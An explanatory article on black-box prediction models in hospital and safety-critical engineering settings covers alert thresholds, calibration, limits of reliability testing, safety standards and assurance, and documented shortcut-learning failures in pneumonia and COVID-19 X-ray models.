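# Black-box models in clinical and safety decisions: what a system description and its operating boundaries should state

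## What makes a decision model a black box?

A black-box model is a computer model whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose calculations they cannot follow. Hospitals use such models to estimate which patients are about to get worse, and aircraft makers are trying them out in equipment where a wrong output could kill people. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) counts prediction among the most established uses of AI in medicine. A clinician who cannot follow the calculations has to rely on the developer's documentation, which consists of a system description and a list of operating boundaries. The system description explains in plain language what the model is for, how it works in general, what data it came from, how well it performs and where it fails. The operating boundaries define the only conditions under which the developer claims that the model performs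 as described.

A hypothetical ward model, used here for illustration, estimates whether an adult on a general hospital ward will move to intensive care or die within the next 24 hours. Its developers had the records of 120,000 adult admissions to three urban teaching hospitals from 2018 to 2022, and the model takes 24 inputs from each patient's chart. eCARTv5, a real early-warning score that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared for hospital wards, predicts the same events over the same 24 hours.

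### How old records become an alert

Conventional medical software follows rules that a person wrote, such as showing a warning if the temperature exceeds a certain value. The developers of a learned model instead start with past cases whose outcomes they already know and arrange them in a table. *Artificial intelligence, machine learning, and deep learning for clinical outcome prediction* describes a layout in which each row holds one patient or observation and each column holds one property, such as age or blood type. Such a property is called an input, a feature or a predictor. Another column records what happened to the patient.

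That further column is the target, which the model is meant to predict. Someone has to choose it, because hospital records have no entry called "deterioration". *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a death on the ward or a direct transfer to intensive care within 24 hours of a score, and uses the time of the last recorded vital sign as the time of death. The definition is sensible, but a patient who deteriorated overnight and recovered on the ward thanks to good nursing counts as a non-event, both in eCARTv5 and in the invented model.

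The next step is to fit the model. In the simplest form, the model multiplies each input by a number, called its weight, and adds up the results. A fitting program starts with provisional weights, compares the outputs with the known outcomes, adjusts the weights to reduce the errors, and repeats this until further adjustment stops helping. The fitted numbers are the model's parameters. eCARTv5 has a more complex form, called gradient-boosted trees. The program builds a small tree of yes-or-no questions, then adds more trees, each built to correct the remaining errors, and the model adds up the results of all of them. Churpek and colleagues fitted it with 97 inputs on 901,491 admissions to seven hospitals in Illinois. They then validated it, which means testing it on data not used to build it, at 21 hospitals in other states.

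A model with a handful of weights can be written on an index card. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024), a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models by Collins, Moons and colleagues, observes that more flexible methods typically yield no simple equation. Sometimes a reader of the published study cannot even tell which predictors the model uses.

The finished model gives each new patient a score, which may not be a probability, though it is easily mistaken for one. Churpek and colleagues rescaled eCARTv5's output to 0–100 and set the threshold for moderate risk at 93. In their retrospective validation, deterioration within 24 hours followed only 9.0% of scores at or above that threshold, so a nurse who read 93 as a 93% chance of deterioration would overestimate the risk about tenfold.

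Somebody also has to pick the threshold at which a score becomes an alert. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, argue that no statistician can calculate it from the data alone, because it depends on what the two possible errors cost. Let C be the harm of acting on a patient who did not need it, and B the benefit of acting on one who did. For a patient whose risk is r, acting pays when r × B exceeds (1 − r) × C. The break-even point, and so the threshold, is

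t = C / (C + B).

Their worked example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Counting deaths and severe complications per hundred patients, they put C at 5 and B at 80, which gives a threshold of 5/85, or about 6%. A hospital with long waiting lists might reasonably treat false alarms as more harmful, since they delay treatment for people who need it, and would then set a higher threshold for the same model.

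### Reading the ward model's figures

Each case is one patient, scored once by the ward model. The event, transfer to intensive care or death, follows in 2% of cases. The model's sensitivity is 60%, meaning that it gives an alert for 60% of patients who have the event. Its specificity is 95%, meaning that it gives no alert for 95% of patients who don't have the event. For 1,000 cases, these percentages give the following counts.

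| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event within 24 hours | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| No event | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 61 | 939 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are right, is 12 out of 61, or about 20%. About four in five alerts are false, even with a specificity of 95%, because the 5% error rate applies to 980 people and the 60% hit rate to only 20. Accuracy would be an even worse guide, because the ward model is right in 943 cases out of 1,000, while a program that never gave an alert would be right in 980.

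Positive predictive value also changes with the event rate. In a hospital where the event follows in 1% of cases, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 6 true alerts and about 50 false ones per 1,000 cases, so only 11% of alerts would be right. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 admissions to the Yale New Haven hospitals. One of them, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), is a points score that staff can add up without a computer. At a threshold of 5 points, its sensitivity was 51.5% and its specificity 94.5%, not far from the ward model's, but its positive predictive value was 9.5%. These figures imply that an event followed only about one observation in a hundred.

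For the figures above, Edelson and colleagues counted each observation separately. When they counted whole admissions instead, NEWS had reached 5 points at some stage before the event in 84.2% of the admissions that ended in deterioration. The same score at the same threshold therefore has a sensitivity of 51.5% per observation or 84.2% per admission, and a description that quotes either figure without the unit is not much use.

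A model's sensitivity depends on its threshold. ADNEX had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 61% at a 6% threshold, but 76% and 90% at a 50% threshold. Wynants and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report results at several thresholds. The ward model's figures of 60% and 95% likewise apply to one alert setting.

None of these figures measures calibration, the agreement between the risks a model gives and how often the event occurs. If the ward model is well calibrated and gives 100 patients a risk of 10% each, about ten of them will go to intensive care or die. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, distinguish calibration from discrimination, the degree to which patients who will have the event get higher scores than patients who will not. Researchers usually summarize discrimination as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve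 (AUROC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

A model can have good discrimination but poor calibration. Van Calster and colleagues compare two models of heart-disease risk that other researchers tested on two million people in the United Kingdom. QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham had similar AUROCs, 0.771 and 0.776, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the customary 20% threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2. Calibration can also worsen when a model is used in a new setting. A model developed where the event is common tends to overestimate risk where it is rarer. University hospitals may see more events than regional ones, which is a reason for caution about using a model fitted at three teaching hospitals elsewhere.

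### Secrecy, lack of training and sheer size

A decision model can be a black box for more than one reason. In 2016, Jenna Burrell drew the distinction that most later writers use, and *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) restates it for medicine. A company or government may conceal how the system works, the user may lack the technical knowledge to understand it, or the calculation itself, which optimises over a great many dimensions at once, may not match the way people reason. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that Burrell's purpose was practical, because different forms of opacity call for different remedies.

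A system description can remove much of the secrecy around a decision model without including the code, if the developer is willing to write one. COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again, does not consider how serious the current crime is. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, thinks many judges may not know this. One sentence in a system description would have informed them, but it may be difficult to get that sentence written. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) points to clear corporate and governmental interests in concealment, and *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) adds that in some cases nobody may even want the secrecy removed.

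A plain-language description helps most when a model is opaque because people lack the training to understand it. Most nurses would get nothing from the ward model's code, but they would learn a great deal from a page in ordinary words about its purpose, data and error rates. *The Tyranny of Data?* proposes wider education in computing and independent experts who advise the people affected. Both take longer and cost more than a well-written page, though an expert can check the page's claims.

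A model can be too large to understand even when its description discloses everything about it to specialists. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that people competent to understand a machine in principle may still fail in practice, because a model has too many nodes and weights for anyone to go through. They could not work out two things, which the philosopher Anders Søgaard distinguishes, according to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026): why the model gives a certain output for a certain input, and why its parameters took the values they did, given the training data. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) names sensitivity to initial conditions as one cause of the second problem, so even the arbitrary starting values of the fitting may matter. The ward model's description can state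 that the model was trained on 120,000 admissions, but not why those admissions produced these parameters.

A description can still report everything learned by testing the model from outside. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that disclosures useful for accountability are often possible even for algorithms that no one can explain. It also warns against taking claims of unavoidable opacity at face value, since whoever deploys the algorithm chose it and could have chosen a simpler one.

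### Descriptions, case explanations and interpretable models

Suppose a ward model gives an alert for a patient during the night. The nurse can read in the system description that the model was developed with data from adults at three urban teaching hospitals and that about one in five of its alerts is correct. This information is the same for every patient and every alert, so it doesn't explain why this patient's score went up.

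A case explanation is an account of why the model gave one particular output. Software usually produces it afterwards, for example by listing the inputs that most influenced the score or by retrieving a similar past patient for comparison. Rudin objects that such an explanation is generally a separate model that only approximates the original. If it matched the original perfectly, the hospital could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about it the other 10%, and the nurse can't tell which kind she is looking at. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* takes the more hopeful view that explanation tools can address both lack of training and the mismatch with human reasoning.

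A system description should include some material that can be mistaken for an explanation of an individual case. For example, Churpek and colleagues rank eCARTv5's inputs by importance. The top inputs are the highest breathing rate of the past 24 hours, the concentration of oxygen the patient is receiving, the lowest systolic blood pressure and the heart rate. Such a ranking is useful because physicians grow suspicious when they cannot see which clinical factors a system considers, as Anna Goldenberg, who was building a model to predict cardiac arrest, told Undark in *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*. But the ranking averages over all the trees in the model, and a laboratory value far down the list might be the main reason for an individual patient's score.

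An interpretable model needs no separate case explanation because it is simple enough for a person to follow the calculation directly. With NEWS, for example, a nurse can see why a patient has 7 points by checking which vital signs contributed them. She would still need a description of the system, because the points do not show how often a score of 7 is right or which patients it has been tested on. It is still disputed whether hospitals should insist on interpretable models or accept a black box that has been thoroughly validated.

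The same vocabulary applies to equipment. Airbus' *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* describes a learned model that finds the runway in camera images so that an airliner can land without navigation equipment at the airport. *LARD 2.0* (2026) finds that published work on such landing aids rarely describes in detail the dataset's design or the operational design domain, which is the full set of conditions under which a system is designed to work.

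## Why are opaque models hard to accept in safety work?

Engineers who write software for aircraft or chemical plants have to persuade an assessor that it is safe before anyone uses it, largely by explaining why each part of the program is there. Nobody can explain the parameters of a learned model this way, so its developers have to rely on testing, which cannot demonstrate the very low failure rates that the most critical equipment requires.

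### From hazard to tested code

DO-178C is the main standard for software on board civil aircraft. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in industry, and several industries have derived their own standards from it. The two standards use different terms but require much the same steps. A gas-fired boiler that will burst if its pressure gets too high can illustrate these steps.

Engineers first identify the hazards by listing what could go wrong, how likely it is and how badly it could hurt people. They then reduce each risk until it is tolerable. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report, gives the order of preference in IEC 61508: design the hazard out, then add guards and protective devices, then give information to users. Software is usually a protective device, here one that shuts off the gas. A system description is information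 for users, so it ranks last, and a developer should not use it to cover a risk that a better design or a guard could remove.

The severity of the hazard determines how strict the remaining steps are. DO-178C has software levels from A, where a failure could contribute to a catastrophic accident, down to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, and at the highest, a function that works continuously must have less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours.

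The engineers then write the requirements, such as "close the gas valve within two seconds when the pressure exceeds 12 bar". For critical airborne software, DO-178C calls for high-level requirements like this one, then low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write code directly from them. The engineers keep a record, called the trace, that links each requirement to the code that implements it. An assessor can also start from any line of code and look up the requirement it serves. If there is none, either the line is unnecessary or someone forgot to write down a requirement.

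Testers work from the requirements too. They try the boiler software at 11.9 and 12.1 bar and with a broken sensor, then measure code coverage, the share of the program that the tests have run. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Code that no test has reached may need another test, or it may not belong in the program.

When the software fails despite all this, someone looks for the cause. IEC 61508 calls such a failure systematic, meaning that it follows deterministically from a cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or other relevant factors. If a programmer typed 21 bar instead of 12, a colleague can find the line, correct it and use the trace to see which tests to repeat.

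### Where a learned model breaks the chain

Developers can write requirements for a learned model as a whole. The ward model's could be a sensitivity of at least 60% and a specificity of at least 95%. Requirements are harder to apply to the parts inside the model. In its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (March 2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) keeps requirements-based methods for the complete system but accepts that the layers that learn need significantly different ones. A fitting program chose the ward model's parameters because together they reduced the error on 120,000 admissions. No single parameter implements a requirement such as "respond to falling blood pressure", so an assessor cannot trace requirements to individual parameters.

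If the training data are the requirements, as a developer might argue, then any gap in the data is also an undocumented gap in the requirements. The ISO/IEC report warns that a model will be wrong if its training data leave out important cases, and that a large number of common cases can bias it away from rare but critical ones.

Code coverage does not help much either, because a learned model's behaviour depends far more on its parameters than on its code. A typical neural network runs the same multiplications and additions for every input, so one test can run almost all of the code. Testers cannot try every combination of inputs instead, because even if each of the ward model's 24 inputs had only ten possible values, there would be 10^24 combinations. Conventional software can have as many, but its requirements sort them into groups that the program should treat alike. For example, if every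 pressure above 12 bar should close the valve, a few tests can represent all of those pressures, but nobody has defined such groups for the ward model.

Testers also cannot assume that a model that is right about one patient will be right about a nearly identical one. eCARTv5 consists of yes-or-no questions, so its score can jump when a single input crosses a cut-off. Any software can behave like this. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that engineers can overload a mechanical part and then trust it under normal load, but that programs lack the continuity that makes this inference safe. However, the boiler program changes its output at 12 bar because somebody decided that it should, so a tester knows to look there. In a learned model, the fitting program picks the cut-offs, and there may be thousands of them.

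Opaque models are also harder to repair. Suppose the ward model gives no alert for a patient who then dies. The software ran correctly, and a required sensitivity of 60% allows for missed events, so the death does not show that the model broke any requirement. There may be no faulty line or parameter to correct. The developers can retrain the model with more cases of that kind, but retraining may change any of its parameters, and so change its output for patients the old model got right.

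The ISO/IEC report says that a learned model can be transparent and complete enough to meet functional-safety requirements where scientists already understand how the inputs determine the output. Learned models are hardest to defend where there is no theory to compare them with, and the lack of a theory is often why developers turned to machine learning.

### Why more testing does not fill the gap

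Suppose a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failure. If the true probability of failure per trial is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

A run of 3,000 trials without a failure supports a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 trials. The same ratio applies to hours of operation if the failure rate is constant. The customary limit for catastrophic failures in airliners is one in a billion hours, so a tester would need 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years, to support a claim that a system meets it. Testing a thousand copies day and night would still take about 340 years.

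The limit is less strict than it may look. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at this limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a 30-year life would have about a 10% chance of suffering one such failure. That figure covers only one of the many critical systems on board.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA by calculating how long a tester would wait for the first failure. If a system has a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission, the wait is 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years, but they note that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies. Littlewood and Strigini argue that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and then watches it run for t₀ hours without failure should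 give it a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. After a billion hours without failure, the observer should therefore give the program only a 50% chance of surviving a billion more.

All these calculations assume that failures occur independently and at a constant rate, and that the tests resemble real use. A camera approaching a runway takes many nearly identical pictures, so a thousand frames from one landing are closer to one trial than to a thousand. Repeated scores from one patient can also be related. Suppose a hospital checks 3,000 of the ward model's scores and finds that the software attached every one to the right patient. The upper bound on the rate of such mix-ups is 1 in 1,000 if the scores came from 3,000 patients, but 3 in 100 if they came from 100 patients scored 30 times each and a mix-up would affect all of a patient's scores.

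The ward model's ordinary errors, by contrast, are frequent enough to measure quite well with a few thousand patients. Testing fails where a single error can be catastrophic and has to be extremely rare. This applies much more to a flight-control system than to a ward alert that a nurse then considers.

Finding and fixing faults along the way doesn't make the argument sound. Butler and Finelli took a program from an earlier experiment in which six rounds of repair had cut the probability of failure per input from 98% to under 0.1%. Extrapolating the trend, they found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and that the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a new fault, so confidence has to be rebuilt through failure-free running afterwards. This worry is surely greater for a learned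 model, since retraining can change its behaviour on any input.

Butler and Finelli's expected test time falls to 1.3 years if a system needs only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second. They doubt that many real systems meet these conditions, partly because someone must also check whether each answer was correct. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computers have since made very long simulated tests feasible, but think the doubt is now whether the test equipment and the source of correct answers can be trusted. They also deny ever having proposed a fixed numerical limit. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. For the ward model, each test needs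 a patient whose outcome is known, and faster computers can't make those outcomes available sooner.

This arithmetic also applies to conventional software. Nobody has shown by testing alone that conventional flight software fails less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini caricature DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, as requiring a very low failure probability, admitting that nobody can prove it, and settling for some other, insufficient method. Similarly, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validation at its top level while noting that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

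Assessors have instead relied on the chain of requirements, traces and reviews, but the evidence for it is weaker than its reputation suggests. The US National Academies warn that even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives a formula for how much confidence past success justifies. If an assessor starts with no opinion and sees n successes in n projects, the probability that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten flawless projects therefore leave a one-in-twelve chance that the eleventh will miss its target. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini still found little hard evidence that the practices in IEC 61508 work.

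Defenders of learned models can fairly say that the old method never proved what people assumed it had. That is a reason to be modest about conventional software, but it doesn't strengthen the case for learned models, which have lost most of the chain and have to depend even more on testing. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission consider most AI systems too complex for testing alone to give any significant assurance of safety.

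### What operators, investigators and liable parties need

According to nuclear regulators, reactor operators can memorise their plant's logic circuits and notice when one misbehaves. If a reading looks odd, they compare it with another instrument. They can't check a black-box model in these ways. The regulators expect some operators to second-guess everything it suggests and others to trust it so completely that they stop monitoring and no longer serve as a backup. Operators need only a brief explanation. EASA distinguishes the detailed information that developers and investigators want from the explanation a pilot can use, which has to arrive in time and suit the task.

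After an accident, investigators want to know why it happened and whether it could happen elsewhere. The second question is pressing for software because every aircraft in a fleet may carry the same model. EASA wants AI-based systems to record data for investigations as well as for monitoring in use. With a good recording, investigators can rerun the model on the same inputs, then change them one at a time to see which ones affected the output. They may still not learn why training produced a model that responds this way, and without knowing that, they will struggle to tell which other situations are dangerous.

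People who may be held liable need a record of what they did to prevent the accident. A boiler manufacturer can produce the requirement, the trace and the test results, and an injured worker's lawyer can search the same file for a step that someone skipped. With a learned model, both sides have an error rate, which indicates that some failures will occur but doesn't explain why this one did. The person operating the system may still be held responsible. Under EASA's guidance, the end user remains accountable for operations even where the system selects and carries out actions under the user's oversight, so a pilot could be held accountable for a decision she had no means of checking. The nuclear regulators say only that the human may or may not be responsible for what the machine does.

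### Limiting the model to advice

The simplest response to these difficulties is to limit the model's authority to act. EASA sorts applications into three levels. At Level 1 the system assists and a person takes every decision and action, at Level 2 it may act while a person supervises, and at Level 3 it has full authority. The 2024 guidance covers only Levels 1 and 2. EASA also said that it would at first refuse learned components at the two highest assurance levels for aircraft equipment, A and B. It set a lower maximum, level D, for unsupervised learning, in which the training data contain no correct answers. The ward model would count as Level 1, since it only alerts a nurse.

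A model that only gives advice can still do harm. The nuclear regulators imagine a model that studies maintenance records and recommends skipping some of the work on a power station's turbine. Skipping the work isn't directly dangerous, but a less well-maintained turbine may trip more often, each trip may shut down the reactor, and the shutdowns put extra demands on the reactor's safety systems. The engineers who accepted the advice may never connect it to those extra demands. Limiting a model to advice is a real protection when a person has the time and means to verify an output before acting on it, but otherwise it mostly changes who gets the blame.

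### Putting a conventional safeguard around it

A second approach is to leave the model opaque but limit the effects of its errors. The nuclear regulators recommend placing conventional software between the model and the equipment, so that only outputs within a safe range get through. The ISO/IEC report also describes supervision functions that keep a system within safe limits.

The gain can be enormous. Suppose a learned controller gives an unsafe command at most once in 10,000 hours, and a separate limiter fails to block an unsafe command at most once in 100,000 times. If the two fail independently, an unsafe command gets through about once in a billion hours:

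10⁻⁴ per hour × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

By the 3/n rule, testers could support these two figures with 30,000 hours (about three and a half years) and 300,000 simulated commands, all without a failure. Confidence that both figures hold would be somewhat below 95%, and the simulated commands would have to resemble the unsafe ones the controller actually gives.

The nuclear regulators would probably reject the first figure. They state that there is currently no method for quantifying the failure probability of an AI component, and that reliability may have to come from the surrounding architecture. A cautious designer would therefore assume nothing about the model's reliability and set the limits so that every permitted output is safe. The limiter is ordinary software with written requirements, so DO-178C or IEC 61508 applies in full.

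This works only if a simple rule can recognise an unsafe output, as it can for a valve position or a rate of descent. The ward model's worst error, however, is giving no warning when one is needed, and no limit on its output will catch that. The hospital could have nurses calculate NEWS, the points score, alongside it and respond to a high value from either, but the two would not fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini report that when separate teams write programs for the same task, the programs tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Both scores are likely to miss a patient whose vital signs stay normal until an hour before a collapse.

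### Building a safety case

Developers can also write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting, with evidence for each claim. For the ward model, the top claim might be that using it on this hospital's adult wards does not put patients at greater risk. Developers would support it with claims that the patients in the training data resemble the hospital's, that alerts reach a nurse in time, and that patients without an alert still get their usual observations. The last claim is especially valuable because it holds even when the model is wrong.

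In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for writing the part of the safety case that concerns the learned component. Its six stages are defining the scope, setting safety requirements for the model, managing the data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has an argument template that developers fill in with their own evidence, and they return to earlier stages if that evidence is too weak. Developers therefore trace requirements to data and test results instead of to code.

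EASA's own substitute is learning assurance, which it defines as planned and systematic actions to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The finished component must also meet its requirements, perform well enough on data it has not seen, and withstand disturbances. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and up through testing. EASA's version is a W, with extra stages for preparing the data, training the model and verifying both.

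Developers may not be able to supply the evidence. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) examined how to show that a dataset is complete and representative. A consortium of Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis wrote the report under contract, and it doesn't commit the agency. The consortium identified more than fifteen relevant factors and tried academic methods and commercial tools on aviation data, including tables for a drone's collision-avoidance system. None of the methods or tools isolated even some of the factors, and all needed careful expert interpretation. Much of a safety case depends on the claim that the data represent real use, and that claim therefore still rests partly on judgement.

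Combining different kinds of evidence also helps less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini considered a product with both a good development record and a long failure-free test, and concluded that the two together justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. The better reason to write a safety case is to put the weak claims in writing, where an assessor can challenge them.

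None of these documents is binding. The ISO/IEC document is a technical report with no mandatory requirements, and it acknowledges that mature functional-safety standards either do not deal with AI or, in some cases, forbid it. According to Nemko, a certification company, the report's planned successor is a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The joint nuclear paper carries a disclaimer that it contains neither requirements nor guidance. In October 2024, a month after the paper appeared, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, finished reviewing its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and found them generally sufficient to accommodate AI. The paper states that nuclear-specific standards for AI do not yet give enough assurance where the consequences of failure are high. The two findings are compatible, because the rules may allow an application that nobody yet knows how to prove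 safe. The NRC's next joint project, with French and German partners, concerns language software that helps regulators analyse documents such as event reports, not AI that controls a plant.

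## What have opaque clinical models concealed?

Researchers have found serious faults in several clinical models that had looked accurate in testing. Most of these models had learned a real pattern in their data that was useless or dangerous for the decision doctors wanted help with. The best-known reports date from 2015 to 2021, and one concerns models from the 1990s, so these reports are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it goes wrong today.

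### Asthma as a sign of low risk

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared ways of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs to a probability.

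Another method in the comparison produced rules that people could read. One rule assigned pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying than other patients. This matched the records, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where effective treatment reduced their deaths. In lecture slides, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A doctor who used the rule to decide on admission would send home patients with asthma, whose lower risk depended on hospital treatment.

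The researchers inferred that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern, because the rule learner had found it in the data. They knew several ways to remove it, such as deleting the asthma input or retraining without asthmatic patients. They still rejected the networks for a planned clinical trial, because they couldn't tell what similar patterns the networks might contain. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

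A tester could have checked the networks without looking inside them by scoring the same patient with and without asthma. That test is easy, but the tester would first have to suspect a problem with how the networks handle asthma.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which had 46 inputs on 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died. They fitted a model that adds up a separate curve for each input, plus a few terms for pairs of inputs, so a doctor can inspect every part of it. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. The curve for heart rate also had an odd shape, and they found that the dataset contained no heart rates between 40 and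 120, apparently because someone had recorded every normal value as 0.

A system description could have carried this warning: "A low score means a low risk of death for patients who receive the usual care, which for some groups includes intensive care." The developers could have written it in the 1990s, because they knew the records described treated patients. But they could not have named asthma until the rule learner exposed it, and they might never have found out if they had built only neural networks.

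The ward model could have the same fault. If nurses watch patients with heart failure especially closely and catch trouble early, few of these patients will go to intensive care, and the model may give them low scores. A hospital that relied on those scores to decide whom to watch would then withdraw the care that had kept these patients safe.

### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network to detect pneumonia using images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new images from those two institutions, but only 0.815 on the Indiana images.

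The model had an AUROC of 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, both lower than on the combined test set. It did better on the combined set because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. The AUROC measures how often the model scores an image with pneumonia above one without it. At these rates, roughly 73% of such pairs in the combined set consist of a Mount Sinai image with pneumonia and an NIH image without it. A program can rank all of those pairs correctly by scoring every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without using any information about the lungs. Zech and colleagues ranked the images by hospital alone and got an AUROC of 0.861.

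They then trained a network to name the hospital instead of the disease. It correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. The metal tokens that technicians place to mark left and right were a strong clue, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. Another network identified whether portable X-rays from Mount Sinai came from a ward or the emergency department, with no errors in the test. The researchers noticed only afterwards, when they looked through the images, that the emergency department's machines stored them with the colours inverted.

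Such a clue, which predicts the answer in the training data without being evidence for it, is called a shortcut. To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates encouraged the shortcut, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each institution. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at about 5% in every group but varied how the cases were split between the institutions.

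| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on new images from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model performed on data from the hospitals it was trained on, and the worse it performed on data from Indiana. When the training hospitals had equal rates of the diagnosis, the model performed almost equally well on both.

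The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. Networks trained at a single institution did about as well in Indiana as at the institution where they were trained, and performance fell significantly in three of the five comparisons Zech and colleagues made. Part of the difference in pneumonia rates may come from labelling, since the Mount Sinai labels counted as pneumonia any case in which the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. The model was built for research and was not in clinical use.

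A useful warning would have said, "Pneumonia appears in 34% of the training images from one hospital and 1% of those from the other, and the AUROC within each hospital is 0.81 and 0.73." Any developer could write this after counting the labels and running the test separately for each hospital. Discovering that the network could recognise the hospital took an extra experiment, which a developer pleased with the overall AUROC of 0.931 would have had little reason to run.

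### COVID-19 models trained on two separate sources

In 2020, developers of COVID-19 models made a more extreme version of the same mistake. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, preprint 2020, journal article 2021) reports that many published models had learned from positive images from one source and negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicts the diagnosis perfectly.

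DeGrave and colleagues built a network in the same way. Its positive examples were 408 images from 262 patients, collected from scientific publications and websites, and its negative examples came from the same NIH collection that Zech and colleagues used. The network did well on new images from these sources but lost half of its predictive performance on images from Valencia, Spain. The gap remained when they tried simpler networks and stricter labels.

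They used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, to find out what the network had learned. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left-right markers, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. The researchers then tested the markers by swapping them between one positive and one negative image. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 fell about 280-fold for the positive image and rose about a million-fold for the negative one. Hardly any of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as much effect. The exact numbers matter little because they come from a single pair of images, but no radiologist would change a diagnosis because of a left-right marker.

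DeGrave and colleagues also tried choosing the data more carefully. They trained a network only on Valencian images, with positives and negatives from the same region and research team, but it also did badly on outside data. The negative images still came from one hospital and the positive images from several, over different periods.

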